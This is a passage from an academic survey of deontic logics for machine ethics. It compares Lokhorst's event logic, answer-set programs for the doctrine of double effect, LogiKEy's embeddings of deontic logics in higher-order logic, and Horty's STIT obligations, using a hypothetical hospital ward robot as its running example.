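Lokhorst's language has two sorts, objects (including agents) and events (including processes and states of affairs). Each predicate has a matching function that turns a sentence into a name. Poor(job) is the sentence "Job is poor", while lowercase poor(job) names Job's poverty. Similarly, Eff(g, poor(job)) means "God brings about Job's poverty", and eff(g, poor(job)) names God's doing so. The deontic predicates apply only to names, so "God may make Job poor" becomes Perm(eff(g, poor(job))).

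The ward's approval rule would look like this, with u for unit 7:

∀x (Patient(x) ∧ Unapproved(x) → Forb(eff(u, dosed(x))))

The language is extensional, but it can distinguish the two acts of Ruth's neighbour. Paying the rent and scratching the car are different events, so Obl can be true of one and false of the other. Lokhorst also describes a system in which any two sentences with the same truth value name the same event, but includes it only "for the sake of curiosity". Nesting also works, because names can occur inside names. Perm(eff(a, perm(eff(b, used(copier))))) means "a may permit b to use the copier", which answers von Wright's worry.

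Many of these formulas are Horn clauses, which have one atomic conclusion and a list of atomic conditions. This makes them easy to run in Prolog, a programming language that answers a query by finding a rule whose conclusion matches it and trying to prove each condition. Lokhorst started from a working program, Ronald Lee's expert system DX, and reconstructed its logic. One rule in DX's language is "permit(X: permit(Y: use-copier)) if chair(X)". To find out whether Ann may let Bob use the copier, DX only has to check whether Ann is the chair.

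The basic system cannot express a duty not to do something, or a duty to do one thing when doing another. Lokhorst therefore adds "not", "and" and "or" for events, and then further axioms, until the system proves the same theorems as quantified SDL wherever the two languages overlap. Lokhorst concedes that the extended system loses the computational advantage. Chisholm's problem must also return, since any set of shared formulas that is inconsistent in SDL is also inconsistent in the extended system. The basic system avoids the problem only because it has no axioms connecting Obl with Forb, and so proves very little about either.

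Even the extended system has no names for events that involve a quantifier, so it cannot express "Everybody ought to love somebody someday" directly. When there are finitely many people and days, Lokhorst replaces "somebody someday" with a long list of alternatives joined by "or". A designer could list the drugs in a hospital cabinet in the same way.

### Negation as failure and answer sets

Logic programs have a kind of negation that first-order logic lacks. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, explain that a rule can require some conditions to be true and others to be ones that the program can safely assume to be false. For example:

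Forbidden(give) ← not Approved

The "not" is negation as failure, which holds when the program cannot derive what follows it. Without a record of approval, the program forbids the dose. Adding the fact Approved removes the prohibition. In classical logic, extra premises cannot cancel a conclusion. Dyoub and colleagues think that nonmonotonic logics, in which they can, suit ethics because moral rules have exceptions.

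Treating missing information as false is cautious in the rule above, but not in every rule. A program that permits whatever it cannot show to be impermissible can wrongly permit an act if someone forgot to encode the norm against it. The first test in the Rensselaer double-effect program has this weakness.

Answer set programming handles rules whose negations run in a circle, such as this pair:

Give ← not Wait
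Wait ← not Give

An answer set is a set of conclusions that the program reproduces when we assume them. To test {Give}, we first delete every rule with a "not" condition that {Give} contradicts, which removes the second rule. We then drop the remaining "not" conditions, which leaves Give as a plain fact. The smallest set that satisfies the remaining program is {Give}, so {Give} is an answer set. The same test shows that {Wait} is one too. {Give, Wait} fails because assuming it deletes both rules and leaves no support for either conclusion. The program has two answer sets, one for each option. A constraint, which is a rule without a conclusion, can eliminate options. For example, "← Give, not Approved" removes every answer set in which the robot gives an unapproved dose.

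### The trolley problem as an answer-set program

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, use this technique to implement the doctrine of double effect. They want the program, not the programmer, to do the moral reasoning, so they keep a description of the world that contains no ethics separate from the ethical rules that apply to it. The description uses a version of the event calculus, the same theory of change that lies at the core of DCEC. These are some of the rules, in slightly shortened form:

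| Rule | Reading |
|---|---|
| Holds(P, T+1) ← Initiates(E, P, T) | A state holds at the next moment if an event starts it |
| Consequence(E, F) ← Effect(E, F), Occurs(E, T), Holds(F, T+1) | A state is a consequence of an event that has it as an effect, if both are actual |
| Undesirable(E) ← Effect(E, neg(R)) | An event is undesirable if it ends a right, such as being alive |
| Impermissible(A) ← Consequence(A, E1), Prevents(E1, E2), Undesirable(E1), Undesirable(E2) | An action is impermissible if it causes a bad event that prevents another bad event |

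Other rules link consequences into chains. A state is a cause of an event if the event required that state and occurred. An event prevents a second event if it removes one of the second event's requirements, all the others were met, and the second event did not occur.

In the test case, a train stands on section 0 of the main track, with five workmen on section 4. One person is on section 3 of a side track, and an onlooker stands on a bridge. At time 0 the agent either throws the switch or pushes the onlooker onto section 2. The train then moves and crashes automatically whenever the conditions for either event hold.

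If the agent pushes, the train hits the onlooker at time 2 and stops. This crash is undesirable because it ends a life, and it prevents the crash into the five, so the last rule in the table makes the push impermissible. The push is not bad in itself, since its only direct effect is to move the onlooker. If the agent throws the switch, the train hits the person on the side track at time 4. That crash prevents nothing, because the switch kept the train away from the five. The switch also passes another rule, which compares the numbers of people affected. The program generates one answer set for each action and discards those with impermissible actions, leaving only the switch.

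Swapping the numbers of people on the two tracks makes throwing the switch impermissible too. The program should then have no answer set, because its choice rule requires the agent either to throw the switch or to push, with no option to do nothing.

In the printed answer set for the switch, the agent diverts the train at time 0 but the train also runs on, so at time 1 it is on both tracks. A priority between events then stops it from continuing along the main track. The error does not change the verdict, so a designer who checked only the verdict would miss it.

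### Causal chains and counterfactuals

Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya wrote a logic program for the trolley problem in 2007. Its rules directly classified the killing as intentional if the agent pushed someone and as unintentional if the agent threw the switch. Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer has then already made the moral judgement, and has to make it again for every new dilemma.

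Pereira and Saptawijaya's later *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* gives a general method based on Judea Pearl's theory of causal models. A harm counts as a means to a goal if the goal would have failed without it. To test this, the program finds background facts that explain what happened, removes the harm from the model, and checks whether the goal still follows. Their *Counterfactual in Critical Morality* (2015) applies the test to terror bombing and finds it impermissible, because the bomber achieves the goal through the civilian deaths. In the version of the trolley problem where the train hits an onlooker, the five would have died without the collision, but in the version with a side track, they would have lived even if nobody had been on it.

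Berreby and colleagues avoid defining causes counterfactually because that definition fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she does not. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but she still broke it. The same problem arises when deciding whether a harm is a means or a side effect. If a barrier further along the track would have stopped the train had the onlooker's body not done so, the five would have been safe without the onlooker's death. A simple counterfactual test would therefore classify the death as a side effect, even though it stopped the train. Following the actual chain of events classifies it as a means, which is the better answer.

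Counterfactuals still matter for deciding how much blame an agent deserves. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) traces the causal chain first, then runs alternative versions of the scenario to check, for example, whether the outcome was avoidable. It also represents omissions and distinguishes causing a harm from enabling someone else to choose it. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, Pat causes the harm and John enables Pat's action.

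In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) extend this line of work to simultaneous events. In one of their examples, two factories discharge wastewater into a lake at once, and either discharge alone would have left a village without drinking water. Removing just one discharge would not have changed the result, so a simple counterfactual test identifies no cause. Their definition identifies both factories as causes. It follows the legal scholar Richard Wright's test, under which a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. They prove that their answer-set translation of this definition is sound and complete, so the program derives exactly the causal relations that the definition implies. The framework assumes that the outcomes of actions are certain, but the effects of a drug dose,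 for example, often are not.

### Why these researchers prefer programs

Dyoub and colleagues argue that for people to trust a machine, it must explain its decisions as well as have its behaviour verified. Logic programs can explain their decisions because people can read the rules and trace a verdict back to its causes. This is a good argument against opaque machine-learning systems, which are their main target. It is a weaker argument for choosing logic programs over DCEC, which also runs on a computer and produces proofs that an engineer can inspect.

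A more specific reason is that many ethical principles concern causes and outcomes. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, encode eight principles, five of them consequentialist, and only their version of Kant's rule against using people merely as means refers to an agent's aims. They test all eight on a doctor who has to choose between three experimental treatments, each for a group of 100 patients:

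| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Killed | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Act utilitarianism | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Kant's rule | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Gamma saves the most people, but 30 of those it cures survive only because they receive organs from the 30 it kills. The program derives that these deaths lead to cures, so double effect forbids Gamma. Alpha fails because it kills more people than it cures. These verdicts assume that the good means helping patients. If the designers replace that assumption with respect for the right to life, every patient whom the treatment leaves unchanged counts as a good outcome, and double effect permits Alpha as well. They can do this without changing the rules for double effect.

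Ava Thomas Wright's thesis, *Rightful Machines* (2018), gives a legal reason for leaving intentions out. Wright thinks machines should follow legal duties, which others may enforce, and not ethical ones. Someone who keeps a contract only for fear of a lawsuit fulfils the legal duty as completely as someone who keeps it out of honour, so a designer can specify the duty without mentioning motives. However, *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that criminal guilt requires malicious intent. A robot could obey the law against murder without reasoning about intentions, but it would need to reason about them to judge whether someone else had committed murder.

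### Intention as the goal of a plan

The 2015 program does not represent intentions separately. Berreby and colleagues equate intending an event with using it as a means, which merges two of the doctrine's conditions into one. Their program would give the same verdict on the Rensselaer group's two self-driving cars, which both hit a dog, although only one has the goal of hitting it.

The Rensselaer group's complaint that a system is only propositional applies to Pereira and Saptawijaya's program. Berreby and colleagues' rules have variables and compare numbers, although the program's meaning depends only on the rules produced by replacing each variable with particular names. Such rules are probably enough for a ward with a known list of patients and drugs.

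The best reply about intention is that a program can store it as the goal of a plan. The 2017 framework contains the beginnings of this in a predicate aim(A, E), by which a designer declares that the aim of action A is to bring about event E. With it, one could add the following rule:

Impermissible(A) ← Aim(A, E), Undesirable(E)

This would stop the car whose goal is to kill dogs, as long as the designers count a dog's death as undesirable and the car's goals can be inspected. The Rensselaer group's own sketch for planning programs relies on the same idea. A separate list of aims would also let a program express Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which permits some actions that use a harm as a means if the agent does not intend the harm. The 2015 program cannot express this doctrine because it equates using a harm as a means with intending it.

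Berreby and colleagues admit that they still handle intention only implicitly, and the results of their Kantian rule depend heavily on how the program uses declared aims. The rule forbids an action if it leads to any event that involves people and is not one of the action's aims. As written, it would forbid a treatment that killed nobody but left one patient unchanged, since leaving a patient unchanged is not an aim. If a doctor's declared aims included killing the patients, their deaths would no longer break the rule.

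A goal is also simpler than a belief about a duty. To represent S2, a designer could add a belief predicate to Lokhorst's method and write Bel(u, obl(eff(u, obeyed(s)))), "unit 7 believes that it ought to obey the supervisor". The nesting causes no difficulty, but the language is still extensional, so if the supervisor is the night nurse, a name for the night nurse can replace s. Answer-set programs do not make this substitution, because they treat different names as names of different things. The designer therefore has to add a predicate to record that the supervisor is the night nurse, and decide which rules let one name replace the other.

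## The view that one higher-order logic should host all the others

The Rensselaer group and the advocates of logic programs disagree about how expressive a robot's logic must be, but both expect designers to settle on a language before they write any norms. Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre think this commits designers too early. Nobody has found a deontic logic that suits every purpose, and Benzmüller and colleagues expect the search to stay open for quite some time. In their framework, LogiKEy (short for Logic and Knowledge Engineering Framework and Methodology), the designer chooses a deontic logic, defines it inside higher-order logic (HOL), writes the norms in it, and uses existing theorem provers for HOL to test both the norms and the logic. If the logic gives bad results, the designer can replace it and keep using the same provers.

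### Sentences as functions from worlds to truth values

HOL is a logic of functions, and each function has a type. LogiKEy needs a type for truth values and a type for possible worlds. "The robot reports" is true at some worlds and false at others, so HOL can represent it as a function, report, that takes a world and returns true or false. For a world w, "report w" is then an ordinary HOL sentence meaning "the robot reports at w". *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) applies this idea to SDL.

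The connectives become operations on such functions. Logicians write λw. … for "the function that takes w and returns …", and with this notation the definitions are short:

- ¬p is λw. ¬(p w)
- p ∧ q is λw. (p w ∧ q w)
- □p is λw. ∀v (R w v → p v)

R is the accessibility relation between worlds. The last line defines "necessarily p" to mean that p is true at every accessible world, using only the "if" and "for all" of HOL. A sentence is valid if its function returns true at every world.

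To obtain SDL, one reads □ as O and R w v as "v is acceptable relative to w", and postulates that every world has at least one acceptable world (∀w ∃v R w v). This postulate makes axiom D a theorem. Axiom K and necessitation follow from the definition of □ alone.

This technique, called a shallow semantical embedding, encodes what the formulas mean without building a separate representation of their syntax. Designers rarely see the definitions because the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL lets them type formulas with O and unfolds the symbols in the background. Two of its tools do most of the testing. Sledgehammer passes a conjecture to a group of automatic provers, and Nitpick searches for finite models that refute a conjecture or show that a set of norms is consistent.

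### System E inside HOL

Åqvist's system E is the logic that Benzmüller and colleagues take through every step. Its preference models rank worlds by a relation ⪰ ("at least as good as"). The embedding counts a q-world as best if it is optimal, meaning at least as good as every q-world, so the clause for dyadic obligation becomes:

O(p/q) = λw. ∀v ((q v ∧ ∀y (q y → v ⪰ y)) → p v)

The condition before the last arrow picks out the optimal q-worlds. The variable w does not appear after the dot, so a conditional duty that holds at one world holds at all of them. A designer who wants the ward robot's duties to differ between a quiet night and an emergency therefore has to encode that difference in q. The whole embedding, including quantifiers, takes about 30 lines of code.

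A short definition can still be subtly wrong, so Benzmüller and colleagues require a proof that the embedding is faithful, meaning that a formula of E is valid in all preference models if and only if its translation is valid in HOL. The relevant models of HOL are Henkin's general models, in which a function type need not contain every possible function. If the embedding were not faithful, the provers could derive duties that E does not support or miss duties that it does. The proof for E matches preference models with models of HOL in which the same formulas are true. Because it is a pen-and-paper proof, it cannot rule out errors in the code, so Benzmüller and colleagues also recommend testing against benchmark problems. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2023) used Sledgehammer to confirm all the axioms of E, and some of the provers needed only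 a few milliseconds per formula.

### Writing S4

S4, "Every patient in pain ought to get the least harmful drug available", needs quantifiers as well as an obligation operator. The embedding defines ∀x p(x) as λw. ∀x (p x w), using HOL's own quantifier. The same definition works when x ranges over properties instead of individuals, although S4 does not require this.

Let "pain x" mean that patient x is in pain, "gets x d" that x gets drug d, and "least d x" that d is available and no available drug would harm x less. An obvious first attempt is:

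∀x ∀d ((pain x ∧ least d x) → O(gets x d / ⊤))

This makes the duty unconditional once a patient is in pain. If Ann is in pain tonight, the formula requires her to get the drug even in the best worlds overall, where she presumably has no pain to treat. The pain should go into the condition of a dyadic obligation:

∀x ∀d O(gets x d / pain x ∧ least d x)

With the definition of O unfolded, this amounts to a statement about worlds:

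∀x ∀d ∀v ((pain x v ∧ least d x v ∧ ∀y ((pain x y ∧ least d x y) → v ⪰ y)) → gets x d v)

For Ann and paracetamol, it means she gets paracetamol in the best worlds where she is in pain and paracetamol is the least harmful drug available. This is close to S4, but if two drugs tie for least harmful in every world, the conditions for the two drugs are equivalent and Ann ought to get both. The designer could instead write ∀x O(∃d (least d x ∧ gets x d) / pain x), which requires only one of them. But "available" then refers to the cabinet in the best worlds where Ann is in pain, which may hold drugs that tonight's cabinet lacks. The English sentence does not show which reading the hospital wants.

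The quantifiers above also range over the same individuals at every world. A designer who thinks different worlds contain different patients can use a few more lines to add quantifiers that range only over those who exist at a given world.

### An extensional host for intensional logics

Higher-order logic (HOL) is extensional, so one can always replace equals with equals. It can still host an intensional "ought" because the embedding treats each sentence as a function from worlds to truth values, and two such functions are equal only if they give the same truth value at every world. Suppose Ruth's neighbour paid his rent and scratched her car. "He paid his rent" and "He scratched her car" are both true at the actual world, but their truth values differ at some other worlds, so HOL does not allow one to replace the other.

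Names need the same treatment. If a designer encodes "the supervisor" and "the night nurse" from S2 as plain names in HOL, the two are interchangeable even inside an embedded belief operator. The designer can avoid this by representing each description as a function from worlds to people. The two functions return the same person tonight but differ at some of the worlds compatible with the robot's beliefs. HOL accepts either encoding, so a designer who forgets to use functions will get no error.

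Benzmüller (2017), in *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction*, notes that higher-order modal logic corresponds to a fragment of HOL once sentences become functions of worlds, although it may at first seem more expressive. This is a problem for any single ranking that places intensional logics above extensional ones, as the Rensselaer group's ray of increasing expressivity does. HOL with a type for worlds can define whatever these modal logics can express, but plain HOL can't state obligations directly because it has no "ought" until the designer defines one. After that, the norms read much as they would in a dedicated deontic logic.

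The method treats two sentences that are true at exactly the same worlds as the same function, so no operator defined on these functions, including one for belief, can distinguish them. Hyperintensional operators, which do distinguish such sentences, need something finer than functions from worlds to truth values. Benzmüller and colleagues point to Daniel Kirchner's encoding of the philosopher Edward Zalta's hyperintensional logic, which adds further layers of abstraction to Isabelle/HOL and helped Kirchner find a paradox in Zalta's theory. HOL can host such logics too, but this takes considerably more work.

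### Logic, theory and application

LogiKEy divides the designer's work into three layers on top of HOL. The first contains a logic or a combination of logics, the second an ethical or legal theory written in it, and the third an application, such as a component that checks whether a smart home handles personal data lawfully. Each layer imports the one below it. If the provers derive an absurd duty from a legal theory, the designer can correct a norm in the second layer or change the logic in the first.

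For the second layer, Benzmüller and colleagues advise designers to ask which concepts, quantifiers and modalities a theory needs before choosing a logic for it. They also recommend checking for contradictions throughout, which catches mistakes in the formalisation and shows early whether the provers are too slow. The third layer is the least developed. Benzmüller and colleagues test theories inside Isabelle/HOL in their two case studies, and leave the control of cars, smart homes and social robots to future research.

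### The data-protection case

The first case study concerns the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Benzmüller and colleagues found that two of its rules, combined with a norm from elsewhere and an ordinary violation, have the structure of Chisholm's paradox:

1. A company ought to process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed them unlawfully, it ought to erase them.
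3. If it processes them lawfully, it ought to keep them, for example because of an agreement with the customer.
4. It has processed some of Peter's data unlawfully.

The third norm comes from outside the GDPR, but a company has to follow both. The researchers formalised the case in SDL and then in E, with quantifiers over data in both, and ran the tools on each version.

| Question | SDL | System E |
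|---|---|---|
| Do the norms and facts have a model? | Nitpick finds none | Nitpick finds one |
| Can the provers derive a contradiction? | Yes, within milliseconds | They time out |
| Ought someone to kill Mary? | Yes | No, Nitpick finds a countermodel |

Mary is another person in the example, and no norm mentions killing. The provers derive the duty to kill her because anything follows from a contradiction. The model shows that the E version is consistent, which a time-out alone would not.

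The success in E is more limited than the table suggests. Benzmüller and colleagues tested in SDL whether the company ought to erase Peter's data, and derived both that it ought to and that it ought not to. They do not report running the same test in E. In E, the norms imply that the company ought to erase the data given that they are protected and it has processed them unlawfully. But norms 1 and 3 also imply that it ought not to erase them given only that they are protected, since the best worlds with protected data are those where the company processes them lawfully. Both conditions are true of Peter's data. An application still needs a rule, which E does not provide, for choosing between these duties, presumably in favour of the one whose condition describes the situation more fully. The ward robot faced the same gap between conditional and actual duties after giving the drug.

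The usual response to such a gap in LogiKEy is to try another logic. Its library already contains Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic, which has an operator for actual duties. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) describes the embedding. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) shows students how SDL fails on Chisholm's paradox, then makes a similar switch to a dyadic logic, which it describes as "one further embedding, not a new tool". *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) uses LogiKEy to check language models' reasoning, with SDL and a dyadic preference logic as interchangeable modules.

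### Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency

The second case study is a better test of expressivity. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive a moral principle from the mere fact that someone acts for a purpose. According to his Principle of Generic Consistency, every such agent has a claim right to freedom and well-being, meaning a right that gives others duties. András Kornai has proposed the principle as a way to constrain artificial general intelligence. In outline, Gewirth argues:

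1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. So the purpose is good in my eyes.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a claim right to them.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, needed more than a deontic logic to formalise this argument. Step 3 quantifies over purposes, which they represent in the same way as sentences, so they needed higher-order quantifiers. The argument also depends on the word "I", so they extended Carmo and Jones's logic with contexts, an idea from the philosopher David Kaplan. A context has an agent and a world, and a sentence's meaning becomes a function that takes a context and returns a function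 from worlds to truth values. A sentence is valid in Kaplan's sense if it is true in every context at that context's world.

Rights are defined in terms of duties. An agent has a right to something if it ought to be that nobody interferes with the agent's having it:

RightTo a φ = O(∀b ¬InterferesWith b (φ a))

Isabelle verified the whole proof on an ordinary laptop in under a second, and the automatic provers could find all of its sub-proofs. Nitpick showed that the axioms are consistent by finding a model with one context, one individual and two worlds. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller add in *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations* that the combined logic also handles different versions of Chisholm's paradox.

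The formalization uncovered premises that Gewirth had not stated. One amends Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", because the formal proof needs the stronger premise that if something ought to be so, it ought to be possible. The others spell out what goodness and interference mean. Without these premises, the argument has gaps that a reader of the prose version could easily miss.

A verified proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, which may themselves be doubtful. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they do not aim to defend Gewirth's theory, and much of the argument depends on two axioms whose problems the formalisation makes easy to find. The first is that if something is possible, it ought to be so on the condition that an agent necessarily regards it as good. This "good" is relative to the agent, but the resulting "ought" is not, so a critic who denies that one agent's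 valuing something gives others a duty will reject the axiom. The second is that someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is not actually possible. This is implausible on a hospital ward, since it implies that whenever illness prevents a patient from enjoying well-being, somebody is interfering with her.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller think that earlier systems, including the Rensselaer group's double-effect program, cannot handle Gewirth's theory unless it is simplified considerably. Their complaint about higher-order quantification is fair, because the version of DCEC used in that program cannot quantify over formulas. But the program reasons about what agents believe and intend, which the Gewirth proof represents only through a predicate for acting on a purpose. LogiKEy can host belief operators, and researchers have used it to solve the Wise Men puzzle, in which people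 work out a fact about themselves from what the others know. Neither group has formalised the other's example.

### Undecidability

HOL is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every question a designer might ask in it. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that some problems expressed in HOL are still decidable. For example, the modal formula □(p ∧ q) becomes ∀w ∀v (¬R w v ∨ (p v ∧ q v)), which belongs to a decidable part of first-order logic, and Isabelle/HOL can pass such problems to specialised solvers. They also argue that their case studies worked well despite undecidability.

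This is reasonable for a designer who tests norms at a desk and can try another formulation after a time-out, but a robot holding a syringe needs a verdict. The data-protection case involves only two people and two pieces of data, so it gives little indication of how long the robot would wait on a busy ward. One of their students met a more serious obstacle with a temporal version of STIT logic, a modal logic of agency. This logic requires infinite models, but Isabelle's model finders search only finite ones, so the tools that worked for E were of little use.

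### Norms without truth values

Embedding a logic is harder when its formulas do not have truth conditions. In input/output logic, for example, a norm is a pair of a condition and a duty, and the pair is neither true nor false. Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *I/O Logic in HOL*, describe how their first attempt to embed it failed. Suppose the norms are "if the patient is in pain, call the supervisor" and "if the patient has a fever, call the supervisor". In the simplest input/output logic, knowing only that the patient has one or the other does not trigger either norm, but in their embedding it did.

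The mistake was to treat sentences as truth values and "a entails b" as "if a, then b". With only two truth values, "pain or fever" always has the same value as either "pain" or "fever", so in HOL it was equal to the condition of one of the norms. The repair treated sentences as functions of worlds again and defined entailment as truth of the conditional at every world. Nitpick then found a countermodel with two worlds, one with pain and one with fever.

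The repaired version only approximated the simplest logic of the family, and Benzmüller and Parent left the proof of faithfulness for later. *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (2023) has since made the task look easier by translating several input/output logics into ordinary modal logics, including SDL, which HOL can already host. *Correspondence and Inverse Correspondence for Input/Output Logic and Region-Based Theories of Space* (2024) still describes the LogiKEy implementation as ongoing.

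DCEC would raise a similar difficulty, because its belief and intention operators have inference rules but no possible-worlds models for a shallow embedding to encode. One could encode the rules themselves, but when Benzmüller and Parent tried this with input/output logic, the provers and the model finder seemed less effective.

### Choosing a semantics

A shallow embedding encodes a semantics, so its verdicts depend on which semantics the designer picks. Suppose Ann is in pain and the ward has two drugs, one risky for her kidneys and the other for her liver. The ranking places both outcomes above leaving her untreated but leaves them incomparable with each other. Neither outcome is at least as good as the other, so no world is best under the definition used above. Every conditional duty is then true by default, and the robot ought to give the first drug, the second drug and no drug. If "best"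 instead means that nothing ranks higher, both outcomes are best, and the robot ought to give one drug or the other.

Parent and Benzmüller encode both definitions, along with a third by the philosopher David Lewis that does not assume that there are best worlds. Isabelle proves that the three agree when the ranking meets all the standard conditions, and Nitpick finds counterexamples when it does not. Parent and Benzmüller also formalise an argument from population ethics for Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. They find that, under the second definition, assuming that "better" is transitive makes the premises inconsistent only if there are finitely many worlds. A technical choice can therefore decide whether an ethical argument succeeds.

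LogiKEy's defenders reply that every formal system involves such choices, and that theirs lets designers see and change them. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, contrast this with "logical imperialism", in which users inherit the assumptions of one fixed foundation without noticing them. They concede that users of shallow embeddings lose tools that work on a logic's syntax. Recent work adds a "deep" embedding, which represents formulas as data, and uses Isabelle to prove that the two embeddings agree. So far this covers propositional and first-order modal logic, and they want to extend it to the other logics in the library.

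They also concede that the case for pluralism is weaker in many industrial settings, where a single well-understood foundation may be the most effective choice. Building a hospital robot is arguably such a case, because its designers may benefit from comparing several logics during development but have to choose one before the robot starts work.

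## The view that action and time matter most

Some researchers would choose a deontic logic by how well it represents what an agent can bring about, and when. They are thinking of norms about conduct, such as "report the dose before the shift ends" or "do not hit the car in front". Standard deontic logic (SDL) does not represent agents, and a ranking of worlds does not show when it becomes too late for the ward robot to put the syringe down.

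Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, compare four sentences about a self-driving car: it will change lanes, it can change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, and it ought to change lanes. A car that slides on a slippery patch may change lanes without seeing to it, and a car that ought to change lanes may fail to. They want a logic with operators for all four, so they choose STIT ("sees to it that") logic, a modal logic of agency. John Horty added obligation to STIT logic in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001).

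### Branching time and choice

STIT models represent time as a tree of moments, and a history is one complete path through the tree. Each moment has a single past but may have many futures, so a sentence about the future is true or false only relative to a moment and a history that passes through it. A sentence is settled at a moment if it is true there in every history through that moment.

An agent acts by narrowing down the histories. Its choices at a moment partition the histories that pass through that moment, so each history belongs to exactly one choice. If unit 7 gives a drug, it rules out the histories in which it withholds the drug, but many histories remain, because the patient's body and the other people on the ward also affect what happens. Unit 7 sees to it that p if p is true in every history that its choice leaves open. It *can* see to it that p if at least one of its choices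 would guarantee p.

Under this definition, an agent sees to it that every settled fact holds, including that two and two make four. A second operator, for "deliberatively" seeing to it, excludes these cases by adding the condition that p is not already settled.

### Horty's ought

Horty derives obligations from the values of histories. One choice is at least as good as another if every history in the first is worth at least as much as every history in the second. The first dominates the second if the second is not also at least as good as the first. A choice is optimal if no other choice dominates it, and an agent ought to see to it that p if every optimal choice guarantees p.

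Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues, in *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, illustrate this with a small model that has two choices and four histories, worth 0, 2, 0 and −1. On the ward, their model could represent a painkiller that sometimes causes nausea:

| History | Unit 7's choice | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Give the drug | Relief with nausea | 0 |
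| h2 | Give the drug | Relief without nausea | 2 |
| h3 | Withhold it | An hour of pain | 0 |
| h4 | Withhold it | A night of pain | −1 |

Giving the drug leads to a value of at least 0, and withholding it leads to a value of at most 0, so giving it dominates. It is the only optimal choice, and unit 7 ought to see to it that the patient gets the drug.

If "it ought to be that p" is understood as in SDL, its truth depends only on the best history, h2. The patient has no nausea in h2, so it ought to be that she has none. But unit 7 has no duty to see to this, because the only choice that guarantees she has no nausea is withholding the drug, which is not optimal.

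The two kinds of "ought" can also differ on the drug itself. Suppose the pain in h4 fades within minutes, and this history is worth 1. The best history is still h2, so it ought to be that unit 7 gives the drug. But withholding the drug might now turn out better than giving it, since h4 is worth 1 and h1 is worth 0. Neither choice dominates the other, so both are optimal and unit 7 has no duty to give the drug. Bringsjord and colleagues stress this difference and warn readers not to take Horty's operator to mean "it ought to be that the agent sees to it that p".

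When other agents are involved, Horty compares an agent's choices separately for each thing the others might do. Suppose h2 or h4 follows if the nurse stays with the patient, and h1 or h3 if she leaves. If she stays, giving the drug is worth 2 and withholding it is worth 1. If she leaves, both are worth 0. Giving the drug is never worse than withholding it and is sometimes better, so it dominates again and is again a duty.

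Dominance is a cautious test. Without the information about the nurse, unit 7 would have no duty to give the drug even if h2 were worth 1,000, because the test ignores how likely each history is. The test can also lead groups to poor results. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) describes a game in which one player has two left shoes and the other has two right shoes, and each decides how many to give away. If both keep their shoes, each gets a value of 2. If each gives one away, each gets 3. But keeping both shoes dominates, so the players do worse by fulfilling their obligations than if both had violated them.

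### Two robots in intensive care

In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello applied Horty's logic to hospital robots, some years before the Rensselaer group turned to the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). Yuko Murakami had published axioms for the logic in 2004 and shown that it is decidable. The group encoded her system in Athena, an interactive theorem prover. According to Dyoub and colleagues, the group chose an interactive prover so that robots could stop and ask humans for guidance whenever automatic reasoning failed.

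In the example, two robots, R1 and R2, work overnight in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after a patient who is on life support but recovering. R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very expensive drug. R1 could end the first patient's life support to provide organs for five other people, and R2 could delay the second patient's drug to save money. In the best outcome, neither happens. The researchers asked whether each of four ethical codes implied this outcome.

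| Code | Duty of R1 | Duty of R2 | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | None | No |
| O | None | Do not delay the drug | No |
| J* | End life support | Delay the drug | No |
| O* | Do not end life support | Do not delay the drug | Yes |

A duty does not imply that a robot will fulfil it, so the proof needs a further premise. The researchers assume that the robots meet their "stringent" obligations, meaning that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that p, then it does see to it that p. In Horty's semantics, however, whether an agent has an obligation depends only on the moment and not on the history, so every obligation is settled and the agent trivially ought to see to it that it has that obligation. All obligations are therefore stringent, so the premise amounts to assuming that the robots do everything they ought to do.

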